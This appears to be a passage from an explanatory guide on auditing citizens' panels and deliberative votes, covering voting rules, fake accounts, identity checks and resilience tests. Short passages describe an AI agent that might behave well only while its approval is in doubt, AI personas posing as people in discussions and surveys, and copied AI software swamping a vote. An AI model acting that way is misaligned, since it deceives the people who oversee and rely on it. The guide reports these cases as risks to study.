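- **Under majority rule**, the lie works if both others are cautious and have evidence of guilt. It backfires if both are keen and have evidence of innocence, because her false report persuades them to convict and she can't outvote them.

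Suppose evidence is right 70 per cent of the time and each juror is equally likely to be cautious or keen. Under majority rule, the lie then helps in about 5 per cent of cases and backfires in about 9 per cent, so she tells the truth. But if 70 per cent of jurors are cautious, it helps in about 10 per cent of cases and backfires in about 3 per cent. A cautious juror with evidence of guilt has the opposite temptation. Both kinds of juror are honest only if the chance that a juror is cautious is between about 43 and 57 per cent. If evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, the range widens to between 26 and 74 per cent. Majority rule therefore allows honesty but does not guarantee it, whereas Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full honesty under unanimity requires everyone to know that they all want the same thing.

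In this model, conveners who ask people to declare their biases before they speak can make them less honest. But the model assumes that nobody can check what anyone says. If members can back their claims with verifiable evidence, the results can reverse, so that unanimity encourages disclosure most and uncertainty about preferences hinders it. A council should therefore ask for photographs and repair bills from anyone who says a cellar flooded. It would then have less reason to worry that declarations of interest, which are useful for other purposes, will discourage honesty.

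### Why the voting rule may matter less after a discussion

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proves that when people can communicate in any form, publicly or privately, over any number of rounds, every voting threshold short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no single person can gain by acting differently.

If a 12-person jury can reach an outcome when conviction takes seven votes, it can also reach that outcome when conviction takes nine. The jurors could settle the verdict during the discussion and then all vote for it. No single juror could then change the verdict by voting differently, under either threshold. The threshold also doesn't affect anyone's reasons for being honest in the discussion, because the verdict is settled before the vote. Under unanimity, one juror can block a conviction, so fewer outcomes are possible.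 The equivalence between thresholds extends to choices among more than two options and covers plurality, Borda and methods that pick the Condorcet winner.

The choice of rule may still matter to a council. The rules share a set of possible outcomes, which may be large, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a real panel will reach. It also covers only one person defecting at a time, while in the runoff example at least eight members have to act together.

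In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested the idea in a laboratory. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion, in groups whose members' interests ranged from shared to conflicting. Without discussion, results differed significantly between the rules, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion shrank these differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. Participants chose to speak to the whole group and consistently revealed what they knew.

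People therefore seem to be more honest than the models assume, though not completely honest. Gerardi and Yariv note that participants in the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues revealed less of their evidence than Coughlan's model predicts. Averages can also hide the people a convener most needs to worry about. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which everyone knew the others' leanings and could send one message. Participants lied little overall. The great majority of unsophisticated participants told the truth and followed whatever most messages suggested, but the sophisticated ones consistently lied and then made the best use of what they had heard. On the river panel, a developer's adviser is more likely than the average resident to be one of the sophisticated participants.

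Discussion also has to be easy. When speaking is a burden, participants say less and the choice of voting rule again affects the outcome. A panel with 20 minutes to talk may behave more like the silent jury than like Goeree and Yariv's groups, so its convener should choose the rule more carefully.

### Splitting one person into several

All these models assume that each participant is one person. Online, this is often unverified, and quadratic voting depends heavily on it. Under quadratic voting, someone with 40 tokens in one account can buy 6.3 votes for an option. If she splits them among four accounts of ten tokens, she can buy 12.6. In general, splitting tokens equally among k accounts multiplies the votes by √k. With 40 accounts she would have 40 votes, and the rule would no longer reduce the influence of her large holding.

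Among the ten token holders, the two large ones have half the votes under quadratic voting if each holder backs a single option. If those two split their tokens across four accounts each, they have two-thirds of the votes and no longer need anyone else's support. In the example from Chandra and colleagues, an objector with 36 tokens loses to five supporters by six votes to ten. Splitting her tokens across three accounts would give her 10.4 votes, enough to stop the AI agent from running. Chandra and colleagues assume that an outside system verifies that each participant is a distinct person.

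Verification wouldn't stop her from giving tokens to three willing cousins, which would have the same effect. Non-transferable tokens would make this harder, though she could still pay the cousins to vote as she asks.

Chandra and colleagues consider their central open problem to be another form of manipulation, in which the AI agent might influence the people who vote on it. The agent holds no tokens in their model, but people judge it partly on its record, so it could win more computing power than it should by behaving well only while approval was in doubt.

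Rules that protect minority groups can also protect groups of fake accounts. Suppose 900 residents and 100 fake accounts vote on an online platform. In a simple majority vote, the fake accounts can change the result only if the residents are split more closely than 500 to 400. But if the convener publishes a list of ten statements that meets justified representation, and the fake accounts agree only with their own statement, the list must include it. They could do more damage under the group-aware consensus score that Anthropic's public exercise used, because if the software treated them as a separate opinion group, they could block any statement by disagreeing with it. A convener who wants to protect small groups therefore has more need to check that their members are real people.

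### Fake participants: cases and forecasts

The largest documented case predates modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, and a single college student who opposed the repeal submitted more than 7 million. The consultation involved no discussion among participants, and the fake comments mostly increased the volume of submissions.

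Language models allow fake participants to argue. In 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Some of the comments included invented personal histories, such as work as a trauma counsellor. The same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answered online surveys as a made-up person and passed almost all the standard checks for careless or automated respondents.

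The Reddit case shows that AI personas can take part in a real discussion without other participants noticing, and Westwood's work shows that common survey checks can fail. Neither shows a coordinated group of AI personas changing the outcome of a deliberation. That is still a forecast, although the necessary capabilities already exist. Looking further ahead, Baum worries that society might give AI systems a say of their own. Someone who wanted to win could then copy the software onto new hardware until the copies dominated the count, and a single attack could change the values of all the copies at once.

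A convener may notice coordination because the agreement is suspiciously complete. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that where someone may have captured a panel, a unanimous result deserves the least trust. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. Suppose 20 members each have independent evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and vote before any discussion. They will all be right less than once in 1,000 times. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has bought the whole panel, then after a unanimous vote the odds are about 13 to one that somebody has. The reasoning doesn't apply to questions with an obvious answer. Nor does it apply to votes after a discussion, when honest people may well agree, which is another reason to collect private opinions first.

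### Defences and what they cost

**Identity checks** deal with split accounts and invented people, but they also keep out real people. Suppose 1,000 residents and 50 fake accounts sign up for a council's online vote. A check of official documents removes 45 of the fakes, but it also excludes 80 residents who have no suitable document or don't want to show it. The check may still be justified if the fakes all vote together and the excluded residents would have been divided, but residents without documents are likely to be poorer or more recent arrivals. Baum lists voter identification among the rules on which American politicians do not always take unbiased positions. Codes mailed to each address are less intrusive, but they miss people with no fixed address and allow one member of a household to use everyone's codes.

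**Secret ballots** protect members from threats and make votes harder to buy, since the buyer can't check how a member voted. They work best when members vote in person behind a screen, because somebody may be watching a member who votes at home. But secrecy also lets members avoid defending their votes and makes coordinated voting harder to spot.

**Random grouping** breaks up factions. Suppose ten of the 100 members are working together and the panel sits at 20 tables of five. If people choose their own seats, the ten can take a majority at three tables. If the council assigns seats at random, they will have a majority at some table in only about one meeting in eight. But about eight tables will then include at least one of them, so more people will hear their arguments. If the council also lets tenants or teenagers meet on their own beforehand, it must offer other groups the same chance,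 including ones it suspects.

**Delayed display of results** makes strategic voting harder to plan. If the running totals stay hidden until voting closes, the park's supporters can't tell how many of them should switch to the flats. The delay also prevents early fake votes from looking like public enthusiasm. Hiding results is most harmful on platforms such as Polis, where participants rely on seeing them emerge. A convener could show which statements divide people without giving totals, or update the display once a day.

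**Published audit data** lets outsiders recount the votes, try other voting rules and look for blocs of accounts that behave alike. But with ten options there are so many possible rankings that an unusual one can identify the person who submitted it. That would break ballot secrecy and let anyone who bought a vote check how it was cast. The council could publish only how many members preferred each option to each other option, which is enough to recalculate Copeland and Borda but not a runoff. For a runoff, the council would do better to give the full ballots to an independent auditor and publish the auditor's findings, if residents trust the auditor.

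Which of these defences the river panel needs depends on how people join. Twenty members invited by post and meeting in a hall are unlikely to include a fake participant, so the council can concentrate on private first opinions, secret ballots and a voting rule announced in advance. An online stage that anyone can join needs much more protection. The council could reduce the danger by using that stage only to collect options and arguments, and leaving the votes to the panel. The panel would lose nothing by considering a good argument for the park, even if it came from a fake account. Thousands of fake comments wouldn't count as votes, though they would waste the time of whoever had to read them.

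## Testing whether the decision would hold

Even a careful convener ends up with one decision from one panel. The members might have decided differently if the lottery had picked other people or if they had sat at other tables. A resilience test asks whether the decision would survive six changes:

- another valid panel from the same population;
- another order of speakers or another grouping of members;
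- another reasonable voting rule;
- the removal of the most influential participants;
- the passage of time;
- contact with the people who must accept the decision or carry it out.

A decision shouldn't depend on who happened to sit next to whom. But if time or contact with the public brings new facts, a decision that changes because of them isn't faulty. An auditor therefore has to ask why a decision changed as well as whether it did.

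### An audit of the 100 members

In the enlarged river panel, 40 members put the park first, 35 the car park and 25 the flats, but members preferred the flats to the park by 60 to 40. Ten changed votes would make this a tie, and 11 would reverse it.

The next table shows how many members would have to submit a different ranking to change the overall winner.

| Rule | Winner | Changed rankings needed |
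|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Park | 3 |
| Runoff | Car park | 6 |
| Borda | Flats | 11 |
| Copeland | Flats | 11 |

The flats are the hardest winner to overturn, but they win only if the council uses Borda or Copeland. The result therefore depends more on the voting rule than on any small group of members.

An auditor should count only rules that someone could have defended before seeing the rankings. Plurality is a weak challenge here because it picks the option that 60 members like least. The runoff is a more serious challenge because many countries use it to elect presidents.

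The auditor can also estimate what another panel would do. If 60 per cent of the town prefers the flats to the park, a random panel of 100 has a majority for the flats about 97 per cent of the time.

| Share of the town preferring the flats | Majority for the flats, panel of 25 | Majority for the flats, panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 97% |
| 55% | 69% | 82% |
| 51% | 54% | 54% |

If a town is divided 60 to 40, two separate panels of 25 would disagree about a quarter of the time. If it is almost evenly divided, even a 100-member panel's decision is little better than a coin toss.

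But the council doesn't know how the town is divided. It knows only that one panel split 60 to 40, which could easily happen if 55 per cent of the town supported the flats. Allowing for this uncertainty, a second random panel of 100 would have a majority for the flats about 91 per cent of the time.

These figures are approximate because real panels are not simple random samples. Quotas probably make results steadier when the quota groups hold different views, since every panel then has a similar mix. Self-selection can be a bigger problem, and it can make a larger panel more likely to get the town's preference wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of the town prefers the flats but only 48 per cent of the volunteers do. A panel of 25 drawn at random from the volunteers has a majority for the flats 42 per cent of the time, and a panel of 100 only 31 per cent.

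*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) tested whether quotas can correct for a characteristic they leave out. The researchers drew simulated panels of 20 to 80 people from one pool, with 50 panels for each combination of panel size and quota strictness. Quotas for demographic groups and political party sometimes brought the panels' levels of concern closer to the target and sometimes moved them further away. A quota for concern itself worked at every size where the program could find a panel. Two panels can therefore meet the same demographic quotas and still start with different attitudes.

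### How large a panel needs to be

*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) asks how many members a random panel needs for its decision to suit the whole population. Its standard comes from Fishkin, who argues that an assembly's decision should be close to what the population would decide if everyone deliberated.

In one of their models, a panel divides a budget among several projects. If the panel picks the budget that is best for its own members, the expected loss to everyone else shrinks as the panel grows. The panel size needed to keep that loss within a given limit doesn't depend on the population, so a town and a country need equally large panels. Halving the limit requires roughly four times as many members, and doubling the number of projects requires roughly twice as many.

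Avoiding a very bad result is easier. Suppose the panel must place a single facility, such as a clinic, and picks the spot with the lowest total distance to the panel's members. The chance that this spot is very far from the best one for the population has a guaranteed upper limit, which falls exponentially as the panel grows.

Brustle and colleagues prove how the required size grows, but they don't say how many people a council should recruit. They also assume uniform selection from the population and leave quotas to future work.

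### When two panels answer the same question

Conveners rarely pay for a second panel. One exception was a pair of citizens' juries on AI, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Both had the same facilitators, materials and presentations.

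The jurors chose among three AI systems for each of four uses. System A fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than human experts. System B was as accurate as the experts and partly explained its decisions. System C was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing.

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
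| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The Manchester and Coventry juries voted similarly on everything except recruitment, where Manchester gave each of the three systems six votes and Coventry gave system B 14 of its 18. With only the Coventry jury, the organisers would have reported a clear preference for system B on recruitment, and with only the Manchester jury, a three-way tie.

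If these 36 jurors had been divided between the cities at random, a gap of at least eight votes for system B would appear less than 2 per cent of the time. The juries voted on four uses, so a gap this large was more likely to appear by chance on at least one of them, but it is still large. The cities may differ, or the discussion in one jury may have drawn its members towards the compromise. The calculations for the river panel leave out this effect of discussion because they treat members as voting independently.

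The results of eight Deliberative Polls in Texas agreed more closely. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies each asked a group of customers how to meet future demand. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* describes consistent results across all eight areas, with strong support for renewable energy and efficiency and weak support for giving priority to fossil fuels. *Listening to Customers*, a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, found that participants changed their opinions substantially.

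This is good evidence that the result did not depend on which customers took part. But company representatives and state regulators served as experts and small-group moderators, so a slant in what they told people could have affected all eight polls. The two British juries also used the same materials as each other. To test for such a slant, a convener would have to give one panel a briefing written by different people.

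### Other tables and other speakers

The AmericaSpeaks meetings on the federal budget showed that who sits together can change people's opinions. Seating can also make a panel less reliable than its size suggests. Suppose the 100 members sit at 20 tables of five, and everyone at a table follows one randomly chosen member. The panel then contains only 20 independent opinions. If 60 per cent of the town prefers the flats, the flats win a majority of the panel 76 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent if all 100 members decide independently.

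Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same people would reach similar judgements if they met again. They reconvened online juries on similar cases and changed the members' pseudonyms, so that people didn't realise they had already deliberated together. The juries were as consistent as individuals deciding alone, although earlier research had suggested that chance events early in a conversation would lead juries to different decisions. The result suggests that a jury's decision doesn't depend heavily on how a single conversation happens to go, but it doesn't show that different people would have agreed.

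A council can check its own panel more easily by comparing results across tables. If the flats win narrowly at most tables, seating probably mattered little. If they win unanimously at 12 tables and get no votes at the other eight, the total is still 60 to 40, but the council should find out what happened at each table.

A recount without influential members' ballots misses the votes they changed by persuading others. Suppose three talkative members support the flats. Without their votes, the flats still beat the park by 57 to 40. But when members privately wrote down their opinions before the discussion, only 48 preferred the flats, including those three. Twelve others later switched to the flats, and all 12 say the three persuaded them. If the three had stayed at home and nobody else had changed their mind, the park would have won by 52 to 45.

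The three may have done nothing wrong and simply had the best argument. The council could put the argument in writing, without names, and show it to people who weren't there. If it persuades them too, the decision probably depends on the reasons; if not, the speakers' confidence or standing may have mattered more.

Zaghouani proposes a similar test for statements drafted by an AI mediator. The system would remove certain contributions, redraft the relevant clauses and measure how much they change. Software can do this quickly enough to make testing every participant's contribution practical. However, the test would measure only a person's influence on the text and miss their influence on other people. The method is still a proposal, and an auditor would need several drafts with and without each contribution, because a language model may word the same ideas differently each time.

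### Whether opinions last

A panel's decision often takes effect months or years after its members go home. By then, they may have changed their minds.

America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll, brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States together for a weekend to discuss five national issues. About a year later, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed them and a control group again (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). The two groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement among those who had deliberated.

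That finding concerns voting and engagement, so it doesn't show that people kept their new opinions on the five issues. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, describes more moderate attitudes only as a short-run effect. One of its discussion questions asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". This is weak evidence, but it fits a result from a later event in the same series. Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent during the event and was 38 per cent three months later, so 8 of the 18 points remained.

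A partial return like this has at least two explanations. People may have forgotten what they learned and gone back to the views of their friends and party, in which case their opinion at the end of the weekend was arguably better informed. Or they may have gone along with the group and reconsidered once they were alone.

The river council could resurvey its members after three months and ask for their reasons. It should also ask some residents who were not on the panel, because local events can change everyone's opinion. If the plot floods again in the meantime, a swing towards the park would be weak evidence about the quality of the original discussion.

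### What assemblies proposed and what voters were asked

A referendum can test whether the public will accept a recommendation, but only if that recommendation is on the ballot.

In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 residents spent most of 2004 studying how the province should elect its legislature. It voted 146 to 7 to recommend a system called BC-STV, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. In the May 2005 general election, voters received a second ballot on this proposal, according to Elections BC's *Report of the Chief Electoral Officer*. The question, printed in the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Final Report*, was whether the province should change to BC-STV "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly".

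In the first referendum, 57.7 per cent voted for the recommendation, but the government had required 60 per cent. The government held a second referendum in 2009, with more public money for information campaigns on both sides, and support fell to 39 per cent.

Ireland has held several citizens' assemblies, and some of their recommendations have led to referendums. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that one assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion and that voters approved the repeal in 2018. More exactly, the assembly recommended replacing the ban with a clause that left abortion law to parliament. The government's amendment did much the same, and 66.4 per cent voted for it. Voters did not decide separately on the assembly's advice about when abortion should be legal, which was left to later legislation.

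In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that originated in another assembly, on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's proposals considerably.

| Vote | What the assembly proposed | What voters were asked to approve | Voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | BC-STV | BC-STV | 57.7% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The same | BC-STV, as the alternative to the existing system | 39% |
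| Ireland, 2018 | A clause leaving abortion law to parliament | A similar clause in the government's wording | 66.4% |
| Ireland, 2024, family | Protection for family life beyond marriage | Recognition of families based on "other durable relationships" | 32.3% |
| Ireland, 2024, care | A duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the community | A duty on the state to "strive" to support care within families | 26.1% |

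The care amendment was weaker than the assembly's proposal and covered fewer people. Someone who wanted the assembly's version could reasonably have voted against the government's. The 2024 results therefore don't show whether the public would have accepted the assembly's proposal. British Columbia offers a clearer test because voters there decided on the assembly's own proposal.

Even a well-run test compares informed judgements with less informed ones. The British Columbia assembly studied voting systems for most of a year, and many voters had probably given them much less thought. If voters reject a proposal, the assembly may have been out of touch, or voters may never have heard its reasons. A convener could survey voters on whether they knew what the assembly had proposed and why, then compare the votes of those who knew with the rest.

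Most recommendations never reach a ballot and depend on officials instead. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) describes what followed the Irish assembly on biodiversity loss, which she chaired. A cross-party parliamentary committee supported all the recommendations from the assembly's 99 members, and the government's 2024 response supported all but ten. This is much better than no response, but a government can support a recommendation and never fund it. An auditor should return later and count how many recommendations the government has carried out.

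### Camden: back to the public between meetings

Camden, a London borough, tried a different way of bringing a panel into contact with the public. Its conversation about adult social care, meaning support for adults who need help because of age, illness or disability, ran online from September 2025 to March 2026. It was the first trial of a model called Waves, which alternates between large numbers of residents and a small panel. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases:

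1. More than 1,200 residents wrote what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They spent 11 minutes on average, and the council grouped their answers into ten priorities.
2. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for assemblies, selected 50 people from nearly 800 who were interested in going further, and 41 took part. They heard from experts, ranked the ten priorities and proposed 142 actions, which the council condensed into 71.
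3. The council published a summary and asked all residents what the panel should consider next. It received 564 complete responses.
4. Thirty of the 41 panel members returned. They considered the responses and agreed on what residents should be able to expect from individuals, the community, care workers, the council and central government.

In the third phase, the public could add to the panel's work but not vote on its ideas. About a quarter of those who responded had also taken part in the first phase. Only the 30 returning members voted on the final expectations, and the wider public wasn't asked to approve them.

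The ranking of the 71 actions was a weak point, and the council itself calls it "premature". A discussion platform divided the members into small groups for four rounds of ten minutes and dropped the ideas with the fewest votes after each round. Each member discussed only some of the ideas, so an idea's survival could depend on which group saw it. The council has more confidence in the ranking of the ten priorities, which more members had discussed.

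*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that ran the trial with the council, reports more favourable evidence. The groups were often reshuffled, and members brought ideas from earlier groups with them. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their views in the sessions without a facilitator, although one said that two others had hardly spoken.

Each of the five sets of expectations won between 83 and 97 per cent support in the final vote. The members had decided that 73 per cent would count as consensus. If all 30 voted, each set received between 25 and 29 votes. If the 11 members who didn't return had come back and opposed everything, support would have been between 61 and 71 per cent, still a majority for every set but not consensus for any. The majorities were therefore safer than the claim of consensus, although it is unlikely that all 11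 would have objected.

Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a companion report on what residents concluded, adds that some groups ran out of time to resolve their disagreements. It treats the expectations as a starting point for further work. The covering paper, also called *We Care* (2026), asked the council's Cabinet, its main decision-making committee, to note the expectations, a much smaller commitment than adopting them. The Cabinet could therefore agree to everything in the paper without showing that the expectations would hold when it had to make a decision about money.

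### Unfair decisions that last

A decision can pass all of these tests because powerful people protect it. Suppose the landowner beside the river plot threatens to close the access road if the council builds a park. Every panel hears about the threat and votes for the flats, under every rule and at every table. A year later the landowner still owns the road, so the members still prefer the flats. The decision is highly resilient, mostly because the landowner can punish the town for choosing the park.

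A fair decision can also be fragile. If a well-run panel of 101 votes 51 to 50 for the park, one changed vote would reverse the result. The narrow margin doesn't make the vote unfair to the 50, since it may only mean that the town is almost evenly divided. No procedure could remove that division without ignoring somebody.

Resilience therefore can't replace the other tests of fairness. It shows whether a result depended on accidents of selection, seating, timing or counting, but not whether a stable result had good causes. To check whether a result is stable because powerful people protect it, an auditor can ask members privately how they would vote if nobody could retaliate. If most would then choose the park, the council learns of a preference that the original vote didn't show.

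Power can also make a fair decision look fragile. If a company spends heavily on advertising against a panel's recommendation and public support collapses, the recommendation has failed to hold up in public, but the company's budget may explain this more than any fault in the panel does.

### When to report a split

An advisory panel doesn't always have to name a winner. It should report a split if another equally valid panel could easily have decided the other way, or if defensible rules give different winners and the council never said which rule it would use. Combining the two British juries' votes on criminal justice would put system A ahead 15 to 13, but reporting that the public had chosen system A would be misleading.

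The report to the council could state that, of the 100 members, 60 prefer the flats to the park and 65 prefer them to the car park, but only 25 rank them first. It should add that the park has the most first choices and that the car park would win a runoff. The council would learn much more from these two sentences than from a report that only named the flats as the panel's choice.

A binding decision needs a winner. A council that announced Copeland's rule beforehand should declare the flats the winner and publish the split alongside the result. Changing the rule afterwards because the result is fragile would reward the people who complained most. When a result is close and the choice is hard to undo, the council can also look for a reversible first step. It could lay grass on the plot for a year and ask another panel before building anything.

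Reporting too many splits also does harm. Officials who dislike a recommendation can always call for another panel, and a council that waits for certainty will leave the plot empty. The auditor should say how likely a different result is and let the council weigh that against the harm of delay.

### An audit form

An outsider can complete this form from published records and a few questions to the convener. The last column gives sample entries for the 100 members. "Not known" is the right entry where records are missing, because a missing record is not evidence that a decision would hold.

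| Question | What to enter | River panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Would another panel agree? | Panel size, margin, chance that a second panel would agree, and known differences between volunteers and the population | Flats over park, 60 to 40; about 91% if selection were random; differences not known |
| Did order or grouping matter? | Results by table, who spoke first, and whether the groups changed | Not known |
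| Would another rule agree? | The rule announced beforehand, other defensible rules and their winners, and the fewest changed rankings that would alter the result | None announced; Borda and Copeland choose the flats, a runoff the car park; 11 for the flats |
| Did a few people decide it? | Private opinions before and after, and who persuaded those who changed | 48 for the flats before, 60 after; 12 credit the same three members |
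| Did opinions last? | Date of the follow-up, share who still agree, and reasons for any change | No follow-up yet |
| Did others accept it and carry it out? | The panel's exact proposal, the exact question put to voters or officials, their answer, and what has happened since | Council has not replied |
| Did a threat protect the result? | Who could punish the panel or the town, and how members would vote without that threat | Landowner controls the access road; private vote still needed |
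| What should the council report? | A winner, a winner with the split published alongside, or a split | A split, because the council announced no rule |
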